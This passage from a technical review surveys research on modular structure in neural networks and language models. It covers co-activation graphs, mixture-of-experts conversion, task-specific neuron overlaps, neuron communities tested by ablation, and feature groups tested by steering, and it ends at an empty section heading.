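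Shi and colleagues found a similar benefit from scarcity in networks that learned five arithmetic rules, though they did not first divide the networks into modules. For each rule, they kept the quarter of each layer's weights that influenced it most and set the rest to zero. In networks trained with an L1 penalty, what remained performed the chosen rule almost as well as the full network and did worse on the other rules. In networks trained without the penalty, performance on the chosen rule fell further. This method selects weights by their function, so they do not have to form a cluster in the wiring.

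*Branch Specialization* (2021) reports that when designers split a layer of an image classifier into branches, related functions gather in each branch. Neurons in different branches have no direct links, so this result agrees with the finding that very strong separation can produce specialization. The article also finds evidence of similar groupings in networks without branches, which suggests that branches can make an existing tendency easier to see.

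Specialization can also change while a network processes a single input. In another experiment, Béna and Goodman delayed communication between the modules. When the modules had many links between them, specialization dropped as soon as communication began. It kept falling if the images were noisy, because each step brought new information to share. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it, and when the second appeared, each module at first shifted to representing its own digit. The same module could therefore pass a test of specialization and fail it a few steps later, even though its wiring had not changed.

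## Maps of communities in whole language models

Béna and Goodman knew how their two modules were connected because they had built the connections. In a language model, researchers first have to decide what counts as a connection, because nearly all of these models are transformers, which don't have an obvious graph like the one Filan and colleagues clustered.

### Many possible graphs

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which is a small perceptron that processes each token separately, and an attention part, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it.

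Because all layers share the stream, a neuron in the second layer can directly affect one in the eightieth. A transformer with 88 layers of neurons therefore has links between all 3,828 pairs of layers, while a perceptron with the same number of layers has links only between the 87 neighbouring pairs. A researcher can estimate the strength of a link between two neurons by multiplying the pattern that one adds to the stream by the pattern that the other responds to. Few of these products are exactly zero, so the graph is extremely dense, and it still omits the effects of the layers in between on the signal.

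Attention adds another problem because the amount of information that passes between tokens depends on the text. Two neurons may be strongly linked in one sentence and not at all in the next, so no fixed edge weight can describe their link.

Many recent models also have gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, *g* and *u*, after passing *g* through a function φ. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper about applying the methods of network neuroscience to transformers, works out how sensitive such a neuron is to its inputs. For a single input, the result is

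sensitivity = φ′(*g*) × *u* × (weight in *g*) + φ(*g*) × (weight in *u*)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If φ and its slope are both zero for the current text, the input has no effect, however large its weights are.

Size is also an obstacle. Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, has 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, which form about 3.2 trillion pairs. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, as they do in image classifiers, so *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) maps features instead. Features are the units of a second network, trained to reproduce the model's activations with only a few units active at a time. They are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but retraining the second network can produce different features.

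*A Path Already Walked* concludes that a transformer can be represented by many different graphs. Researchers have to choose the nodes, the texts, the treatment of negative and one-way effects, the threshold for a link, and the random graphs for comparison, and each choice can change the result. Scoring the weights of one layer at a time, as Golechha and colleagues did with Pythia, avoids some of these choices but can't reveal groups that span the whole model.

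### Experts inside ordinary layers

The first attempts to group the neurons of language models also worked within layers, and were meant to save computation. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. In *MoEfication*, Zhengyan Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) converted ordinary trained transformers into models of this kind, after noticing that most inputs activate only a small fraction of the feed-forward neurons.

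"MoEfication: Transformer Feed-forward Layers are Mixtures of Experts" tested two ways to divide a layer's neurons into experts of equal size. One grouped neurons with similar incoming weights. The other built a graph that weighted the edge between two neurons by how often they were active together, then split the graph so that edges between experts had little total weight. A small added network, the router, predicted which experts each input needed. The converted models kept more than 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters.

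This shows that neurons active on the same inputs can be grouped well enough to save computation, but not that an expert has a function of its own. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhengyan Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that neurons specialized in the same kind of function tended to gather in the same experts, and that disturbing those experts' activations particularly affected that function. The grouping became stable early in training, before the functions of single neurons did. Pei, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural Representation*, cite such results as a reason to design language models around groups of neurons from the start.

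### Units that are active together

More recent maps also use co-activation, but on a larger scale. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, studied two small versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They took the 16,384 features per feed-forward layer from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of tools for studying these models. For each layer, they used a million tokens of educational web text to build a network of features that were active together, then found communities in it with the Leiden algorithm.

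Both models had four properties that neuroscientists also find in the cortex, with similar values. The networks had communities, a few features with very many links, activity that did not simply follow the wiring, and a "small-world" structure, in which neighbours are tightly linked to each other but any two features are only a few steps apart. The communities and the most connected features had recognizable meanings related to word pieces, grammar and content.

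Like the correlation graphs of image classifiers, these networks can't show which features interact. The features in a layer work in parallel on the same input, so they can't affect each other while the model processes a text. Any link between them must come from shared causes, such as earlier layers or the text itself.

The text alone can produce clear communities. Suppose half of the tokens come from computer code and half from novels. Ten features are each active on a random fifth of the code tokens and never on novels, and ten others are each active on a random fifth of the novel tokens and never on code. Two code features are active together on 2 percent of all tokens, while a code feature and a novel feature never are. A graph that links features active on the same tokens splits into two communities with no links between them, and Q is 0.5, the maximum for two communities. Within either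 kind of text, though, the features are independent. Shuffling the links would lower Q, so the graph would score higher than random graphs, but its communities would reflect only the difference between code and novels.

Strong correlations also make small-world structure more likely. If two features each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, they must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other. Two neighbours of the same node are therefore more likely to be linked in a correlation graph than in a random graph with the same number of links. This is true of any strongly correlated measurements, whether from brains, language models or share prices.

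Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons across all layers at once. They studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using text samples from a set of instructions for language models. Their method has no links between neurons. Instead, it starts from a table of how active each neuron is on each sample, relative to the neuron's usual activity, and sorts both into *K* groups. Each group of neurons is paired with a group of samples. The method maximizes

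(average activation inside the paired groups) × (balance score)

The balance score prevents solutions with one huge group and several tiny ones. It is the harmonic mean of the groups' sizes, where a group's size is its number of neurons times its number of samples. With 100 neurons and 100 samples, two equal groups each have a size of 2,500, so the balance score is 2,500. If one group has 99 of each and the other has one of each, the score is about 2. The algorithm starts with a rough clustering, then moves each neuron to the group that raises the total score most. It does the same with the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

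Yu and colleagues compared the new method with five standard clustering methods. With ten groups in the largest model, average activation inside the groups was 0.70, against 0.64 for k-means, the best of the five on this measure. This is unsurprising, since the new method was designed to maximize this kind of score. In a fairer test, a simple classifier predicted a sample's category, such as mathematics or translation, using only the average activation of each group of neurons. It was right 75.4 percent of the time with the new groups and 73.4 percent with the best alternative. With 15 groups, the figures were 82.4 and 79.1 percent.

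The groups matched recognizable topics. When *K* rose from 10 to 20, a programming group split into debugging and software systems, and a writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. But these names came from a language model's summaries of the samples that activated each group most. The result is good evidence that different neurons are active on different topics, but weak evidence that the groups work separately.

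The word "decoupled" in the title also overstates what the method can show, because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group. A neuron almost equally active on mathematics and translation still gets only one label. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that identifies each neuron's main function. The method therefore assumes that the groups don't overlap. In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues also don't remove any group to see which abilities the model loses.

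### Blocks of weights and the skills they serve

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) asked which parts of a model matter for which skills. They studied two versions of Llama 2 and a related model, Vicuna, all with about 7 billion parameters. The paper's "modules" are whole weight matrices, four in the attention part of each layer and three in the feed-forward part. This report calls them blocks because nobody had shown that they have separate functions.

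The map has three kinds of node: blocks, 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and 53 skills such as working memory, planning and empathy. The researchers built and divided it in five steps:

1. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each set. The link between a skill and a question set is the number of questions that need the skill.
2. They pruned the model separately for each question set, removing the weights that mattered least for it. The link between a set and a block is the share of the block's weights that survived, multiplied by 1 minus the change in accuracy.
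3. They linked skills to blocks by multiplying the two links for each question set and adding up the products.
4. From these values they built two further graphs. Two blocks have a strong link if they matter for the same skills, and two skills have a strong link if they depend on the same blocks.
5. They thinned out the dense graphs and searched for communities with the Louvain algorithm. For the blocks, they ran it 100 times and combined the results.

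If skills had separate places in the model, related skills should fall into the same community. Bhandari and colleagues compared the skill communities with four categories from psychology: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. The index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and every amount of pruning.

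The communities of blocks had different mixtures of skills, but they were not well separated. Most blocks had a participation coefficient between 0.6 and 1. This measure is 0 if all of a block's links go to one community and 0.75 if they are evenly spread over four. A block with a coefficient of 0.6 or more has at least 37 percent of its links going outside its own community.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the blocks of one community on questions that matched its skills. Accuracy was no better than after fine-tuning the same number of random blocks, and fine-tuning all blocks worked best. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are distributed over the model, with much interaction between communities, and compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals.

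The experiments may have been unable to detect specialization. The random blocks were of the same type as the originals and only one or two layers away, so they may have served similar functions. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs that skill.

The third step is a more serious problem because summing over question sets blurs the differences between blocks. Suppose one set needs skill 1 for 80 questions and skill 2 for 60, and another set needs the reverse. Block X keeps 80 percent of its weights for the first set and 70 percent for the second, and block Y does the opposite. If accuracy doesn't change, X's link to skill 1 is 80 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.7 = 106, and its link to skill 2 is 104. Y's values are reversed. Each block's weights differ by 10 percentage points between the question sets, but its links to the two skills differ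 by only about 2 percent.

The next step removes nearly all of the remaining contrast. X's link to another block with exactly the same profile is 106² + 104² = 22,052, while its link to Y, which has the opposite profile, is 2 × 106 × 104 = 22,048. Real data may contain stronger contrasts, but a graph built this way mostly reflects how much each block matters overall. If the links are nearly equal, the random thinning in the last step could easily determine which communities appear.

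### Neurons that matter for the same tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much clearer divisions. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain, though many of these exact tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

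Each task consists of pairs of almost identical prompts with different answers. One prompt might begin "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and the other "The key on the table", which requires "is". Han and colleagues gave every feed-forward neuron a score for each pair and summed the scores over the task:

score = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × (effect of a small change in activation on the model's preference for the right answer)

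A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer. The score is therefore better evidence of a neuron's role than activity alone, although it only approximates the effect of changing the neuron.

For each task, they selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. At these levels, two tasks share roughly 23 percent and 6 percent of their selected neurons, respectively.

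Han and colleagues also built a graph with the tasks as nodes and their overlaps as edge weights. They linked each task to the five it overlapped with most and clustered the tasks into four groups, which matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, the team disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. (Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7.) The table shows the results by domain.

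| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss on own domain, points | Accuracy loss on other domains, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disrupting the neurons for either language or formal reasoning harms that domain and largely spares the other, which is a strong double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

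The size of these losses depends on the method. Inserting the value from the other prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which does more harm than removing information. When the team instead used average activations in one of the Qwen models, the loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. The domains still differed, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons' normal signals.

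Han and colleagues also checked whether the groups only reflect similar wording. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity matched the domains less well, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. However, these checks don't account for similarity between the answers. Arithmetic tasks all have numbers as answers and emotion tasks have words for feelings, so some of the shared neurons may just help produce a certain kind of word.

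GPT-2 was another comparison because it can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. It showed little separation among the reasoning domains, which suggests that the separation depends on the ability to do the tasks. But the smallest GPT-2 has only about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1 percent is 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

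### Distributed skills and separate domains

The adjusted Rand index is near zero in one study and 0.78 in the other, although both compare groups with categories from the study of human thinking. The most likely reason is that the units differ in size. An attention matrix in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 17 million weights, and a feed-forward matrix has about 45 million. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers. If Llama 2 is organized similarly, every feed-forward block in those middle and late layers contains neurons for every domain, so a map of whole blocks couldn't separate them.

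The studies also look at very different shares of the model. Pruning a quarter of the weights leaves three-quarters, most of which many tasks probably share. Han and colleagues looked at one neuron in a thousand, and the separation faded as they included more:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap of two random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
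| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The last column gives the overlap expected by chance, calculated for sets drawn at random from all neurons. At the 0.1 percent threshold, even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The ratio at 5 percent is small partly because larger sets overlap more anyway. But overlap across domains is still about four times the chance level there, so many moderately important neurons serve several domains.

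The choice of tasks also affects which parts a study finds. A pair of prompts that differ in one word isolates the neurons that respond to that difference. Neurons that do the same work on both prompts score zero, so this design favours finding specialists. A set of exam questions requires reading, recalling facts, reasoning and choosing an answer all at once, which favours finding shared parts.

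The two results are therefore compatible, because a language model may have small groups of specialized neurons within a much larger network that most tasks share. If so, these groups exist but are not near-decomposable parts in Simon's sense. Two groups can share no neurons and still exchange signals constantly, and Han and colleagues did not measure links between neurons. They suggest that the language neurons in early layers process the text first and that the reasoning neurons build on the result.

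### Random graphs and other comparisons

None of these four studies clearly compares its communities with those of random graphs, which has been the standard test for smaller networks.

| Map | Nodes | Links | Grouping method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Jin | Features within one layer | Co-activation | Leiden | The cortex; the abstract mentions no random graphs |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons in all layers, and text samples | Activity of each neuron on each sample | Alternating reassignment | Five other clustering methods |
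| Bhandari and colleagues | Blocks, question sets and skills | Weights kept after pruning; skills needed | Louvain | Chance agreement with categories; random blocks |
| Han and colleagues | Tasks | Shared important neurons | Hierarchical clustering | Shuffled domain labels; similarity of prompts; GPT-2 |

The omission matters most for the map of blocks, because Louvain can find communities in almost any graph and the links between blocks may be nearly equal. The map of tasks is least affected because Han and colleagues fixed the four domains in advance, then shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and showed that the real labels fitted the overlaps far better. For the map of features, a small-world score is normally defined relative to random graphs, but that wouldn't show whether the communities are stronger than chance.

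*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses random graphs to measure small-world structure in language models, not communities. It makes them by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their ends, which rearranges the graph but keeps each node's number of links the same. *A Path Already Walked* recommends that random copies of a transformer's graph also preserve the order of the layers and the density of links, because otherwise a high score might only show that the model has layers.

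Comparing a co-activation graph with random graphs, however well chosen, can't show that its units interact. Showing that requires links measured by intervening on individual units. *A Path Already Walked* proposes a first test in which the nodes are attention heads, the separate units of the attention part, and the one-way links are the effects that changing one head has on the others. The idea would fail if the graph scored no higher than random ones, or if it predicted the effects of new interventions no better than a simple count of components.

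Another approach is to make the interactions sparse enough to map. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early report on an online forum, trains features so that each depends on only a few features in earlier layers. Both the features and their links often seem interpretable, but the fewer links the method allows, the less accurately the features reproduce the original model. Researchers can also group features that activate together and then test the groups. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, removes such groups and reports how the model's answers change.

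## Groups of neurons and features in language models tested by removal

Most of the studies in the previous section grouped units by their activity but never removed a group to see what the model lost. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons, but they chose the tasks first, so they could only find neurons for skills people had already named. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups without naming any task, then tested each group by removing it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons each.

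Two studies gave good reason to expect such groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons account almost completely for how this model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced its addition largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, whereas removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86 percent. The model uses many of the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. These neurons therefore have a distinct function, but it isn't specific to any one task. However, both teams chose a behaviour first and then found the neurons using prompts written for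 it.

### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

Shilov and colleagues' search has four steps:

1. Run ten million passages of educational web text, Wikipedia and mathematical writing through the model, plus about half a million from sources such as computer code and quizzes. At the last token of each passage, score every neuron by its effect on the most likely next token.
2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which makes 150 neurons per passage.
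3. Link two neurons if they make this list together much more often than their separate frequencies predict.
4. Find communities in the graph with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.

The score in the first step is

score = |activation × slope of the next token's log-probability|

where the slope says how fast the log-probability changes with the neuron's activation. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3, the score is 0.6. Setting that neuron to zero should lower the log-probability by roughly 0.6, which nearly halves the probability. As a check, the researchers ranked the neurons of layer 18 by this score on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons, and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays. A random list of 40 would usually contain none.

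The edge weight in the third step is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds its expected value. Suppose two neurons are each on the list for 1 percent of ten million passages. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together 9,100 times, their edge weight is about 256. The researchers dropped edges with a weight below 8.

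They also replaced Q with a simpler objective, in which merging two groups raises the score only if the average edge weight between their neurons is greater than the resolution. At a resolution of 256, the two neurons in the example are just at the limit. This rule doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph, so it avoids the problem that makes Q merge small communities. They used six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 because a value that suits a pair of neurons may break up a group of forty.

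Seventeen neurons were on the list for more than a fifth of all passages. Shilov and colleagues called them "always on" and took them out of the communities.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The researchers then tested the communities on about nine million new prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much an intervention changes the model's predictions. It is zero if the probabilities of all possible next tokens stay the same. If the model was certain of a token and the intervention halves that token's probability, the divergence is 0.69. If the probability only falls to 82 percent, it is 0.2.

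| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The test of layer necessity excludes layers that hardly matter for a prompt. A researcher can remove nearly all of such a layer without changing the prediction, so any group left behind would seem sufficient. A community explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers.

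That set doesn't have to include all of the community's layers. For a community with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8, the researchers tried each layer alone, 2 with 5, 5 with 8, and all three. A community spread over twelve layers has 78 chances to pass, so some communities will pass by chance, and a comparison with shuffled communities is essential.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. A sufficient community can preserve the prediction when the other feed-forward neurons in its own layers are removed at one token position. The attention parts, the feed-forward neurons in all other layers, and everything the model computed at earlier tokens keep working normally, and the community can't make the prediction without them.

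### Six neurons after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues examined six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 percent. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article.

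To see if the six neurons matter generally, the researchers drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When the researchers kept only the six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The community wasn't necessary for some prompts, such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the familiar phrase.

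Removing everything in these layers except the always-on neurons did less damage (median 3.15) than removing the six neurons. Other neurons in the same layers evidently make the prediction worse once the six are removed, perhaps because they promote words like "crucial".

The researchers also tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They switched off everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons.

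| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the members contribute unequally but can partly replace each other. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered, which is a strong reason to find groups first and remove them whole.

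The redundancy may mean that the six neurons all push the prediction in the same direction from six different layers, without dividing the work. Other communities are organized differently. One has seven neurons and copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises its mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The 28 addition neurons divide their work. Feucht and colleagues sorted them into clusters that each track the sum on a different cycle, such as its last digit or whether it is odd or even.

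### One prompt in ten

At least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the new prompts. A single community explained four or more layers on 8.7 percent of prompts and twelve or more on 3.3 percent. Communities with at most 16 neurons were enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7 percent. The best single resolution reached only 5.7 percent, so using several resolutions helped.

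For the comparison, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities had the same sizes and layers as the real ones and included each neuron as often, but they grouped the wrong neurons together. In a separate run with a million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent, while the real ones covered 9.9 percent. So roughly 30 percent of the coverage doesn't require the right grouping. Some of it may come from neurons, like the one in layer 23, with effects strong enough to pass the tests in almost any group. The other 70 percent is good evidence that the method finds neurons that belong together.

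In the same run, ranking neurons by activation alone, without the slope, gave a coverage of 2.5 to 2.7 percent, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Many neurons are very active on a prompt without affecting what the model predicts next, so the maps in the previous section that link units because they are active together may group units that don't affect the prediction.

The researchers had a language model sort the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten prompts at a resolution of 256. The last column gives shares of the prompts that these communities explained.

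| Behaviour | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding back the word "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
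| Retrieval and computation | Multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Phrases, suppression, formatting and grammar make up 86 percent of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation make up 2.9 percent, or fewer than one in 500 of all the prompts tested. One of the computation communities has 42 neurons in four layers and supports multiplication, factorization and unit conversion. Without it, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

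Part of this imbalance comes from the method, since common behaviours are easier to find. The search also leaves out attention heads and covers only the last token, so in "2+5=" it would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions. At each resolution a neuron can belong to only one community, so a neuron that serves two mechanisms is left out of one of them, although pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap. Results also depend on which texts went into the graph. The true share of prompts with such groups could therefore be considerably higher than the 10.3 percent this search found.

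### Whether a group serves only its own task

A group can be necessary and sufficient for one behaviour and still matter for many others. The three tests don't rule this out, because a divergence of 0.5 on unrelated text after removal would not count against the group. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this directly on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10 percent of units, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. They did this separately for large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) and for single neurons. Each table cell gives results for two ways of scoring importance.

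| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that recur | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy loss from removing the task's own units instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Nearly every task uses the large components, so removing one task's set harms another task about as much as the first. Neurons are far more task-specific, but few recur from one example to the next. The two scoring methods' neuron sets for the same task overlapped by only 16 percent on average, so neither set is a reliable list of the neurons for that task.

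This fits what Shilov and colleagues found when they started by searching for groups that recur. Those groups mostly perform small operations, such as choosing a word after "an". Different school science questions need different facts, so there may be no fixed group of neurons for answering them.

### Groups of features that change the answer

Deng and colleagues tested groups by amplifying them as well as removing them. Their groups consist of features instead of neurons. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and three kinds of question, each of which combines a concept with a relation:

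- the capital, currency or main language of ten countries
- the Spanish, French or German translation of eleven words
- five transformations of eight verbs, such as the past tense or a synonym

They built a separate graph for each prompt. It contains the features that were among the five most active in their layer at any token, and it links two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlate above 0.9. They then deleted features that are active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected piece of the graph as a group. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had much effect on the answer when removed.

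The main test was to replace one group with another. After the researchers removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "English" when asked for the main language of China. They could also replace the groups for both the country and the requested fact, so that the model named Abuja, Nigeria's capital, when asked for China's currency. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the amplified groups.

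| Group replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93, 97 and 92 percent. Whole groups worked better than single features. Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation lowered the rates for country facts in the smaller model to 83, 83 and 75 percent.

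Amplifying the groups for three of the verb relations (synonyms, antonyms and the past tense) never produced the right answer. Some verb groups may also have a different function than their names suggest. Amplifying the group for "sink" in questions about the past tense produced "sought" and "slid", so it may represent words that begin with *s*.

Removing a group usually left other abilities intact. With country groups removed, the model still got every verb question and 93 percent of translations right. Removing translation groups left accuracy at 100 percent on the other two tasks and 83 percent on other translations. Removing verb groups affected other tasks much more, lowering accuracy to 73 percent on country facts and 64 percent on translation.

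These results show that people can find groups of features with predictable effects, but they are weaker evidence that co-activation reveals a model's parts. Deng and colleagues selected the groups by hand, partly by looking at what removal did, and sometimes merged several groups for verbs and translation. They also chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate on the same prompts. For country concepts, doubling the best strength lowered success from 96 to 54 percent. A chain of correlated features may also often be a single signal, because each layer adds to the residual stream and passes on what was already there. A China feature in one layer would then correlate with a China feature in the next even if neither layer did anything with the signal.

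### Small parts in a larger whole

Han and colleagues found that tasks shared some neurons even across domains, which suggested small specialized parts inside a larger shared network. The communities of neurons and the groups of features both fit that description better than a division of the model into weakly linked parts. Both searches had to exclude the most widely used units before the groups became visible. Shilov and colleagues left the always-on neurons running in their sufficiency test. When Deng and colleagues removed the frequently active features they had excluded from their search, the model's output became incoherent. Li and Subramani found a similar shared core in Llama-3.2-3B, where the sets for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them entire feed-forward blocks.

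The groups also depend heavily on the rest of the model. The six neurons can ensure that the word after "an" starts with a vowel, but other parts of the model must identify "essential" as a word that fits the sentence.

Better searches may cover much more than a tenth of prompts. That alone would not show that the model is near-decomposable, because these removal tests measure a group's effect on the next token and provide little evidence about its effect on other neurons.

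## Modules that are directions in activation space

Shilov and colleagues ranked, linked and removed single neurons, so every group they found was a set of whole neurons. Nearly all the graphs described so far are based on the same assumption, that a module is a set of whole neurons. But a network can run two separate computations that both use every neuron, and clustering the neurons cannot separate them.

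Suppose a linear network passes two unrelated signals, a and b, through two hidden neurons to two outputs. If one neuron carries a and the other carries b, the graph is two chains with no links between them, so the n-cut is 0 and Q is 0.5. Rotating the hidden activations by 45 degrees makes the first neuron carry (a + b)/√2 and the second (a − b)/√2. The outputs then recover a by adding the two activations and b by subtracting them. All eight links now have an absolute weight of 0.71, so the graph has no groups and its best Q is 0, although the network still computes the same function. Rescaling neurons can also change a score without changing the function.

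Removing neurons doesn't reveal the two parts either. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the outputs to (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which distorts both signals. But subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron deletes a and leaves b intact. This removes a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron and in which each pattern of activity is a point.

Neurons still have a special status where an activation function such as the ReLU acts on each one separately, because rotating the activations at that point would change what the network computes. No such function acts directly on a transformer's residual stream, so there is less reason to expect its axes to line up with anything meaningful.

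A harder case is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. No rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are too few axes. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argues that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. It gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

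### Networks with many tasks

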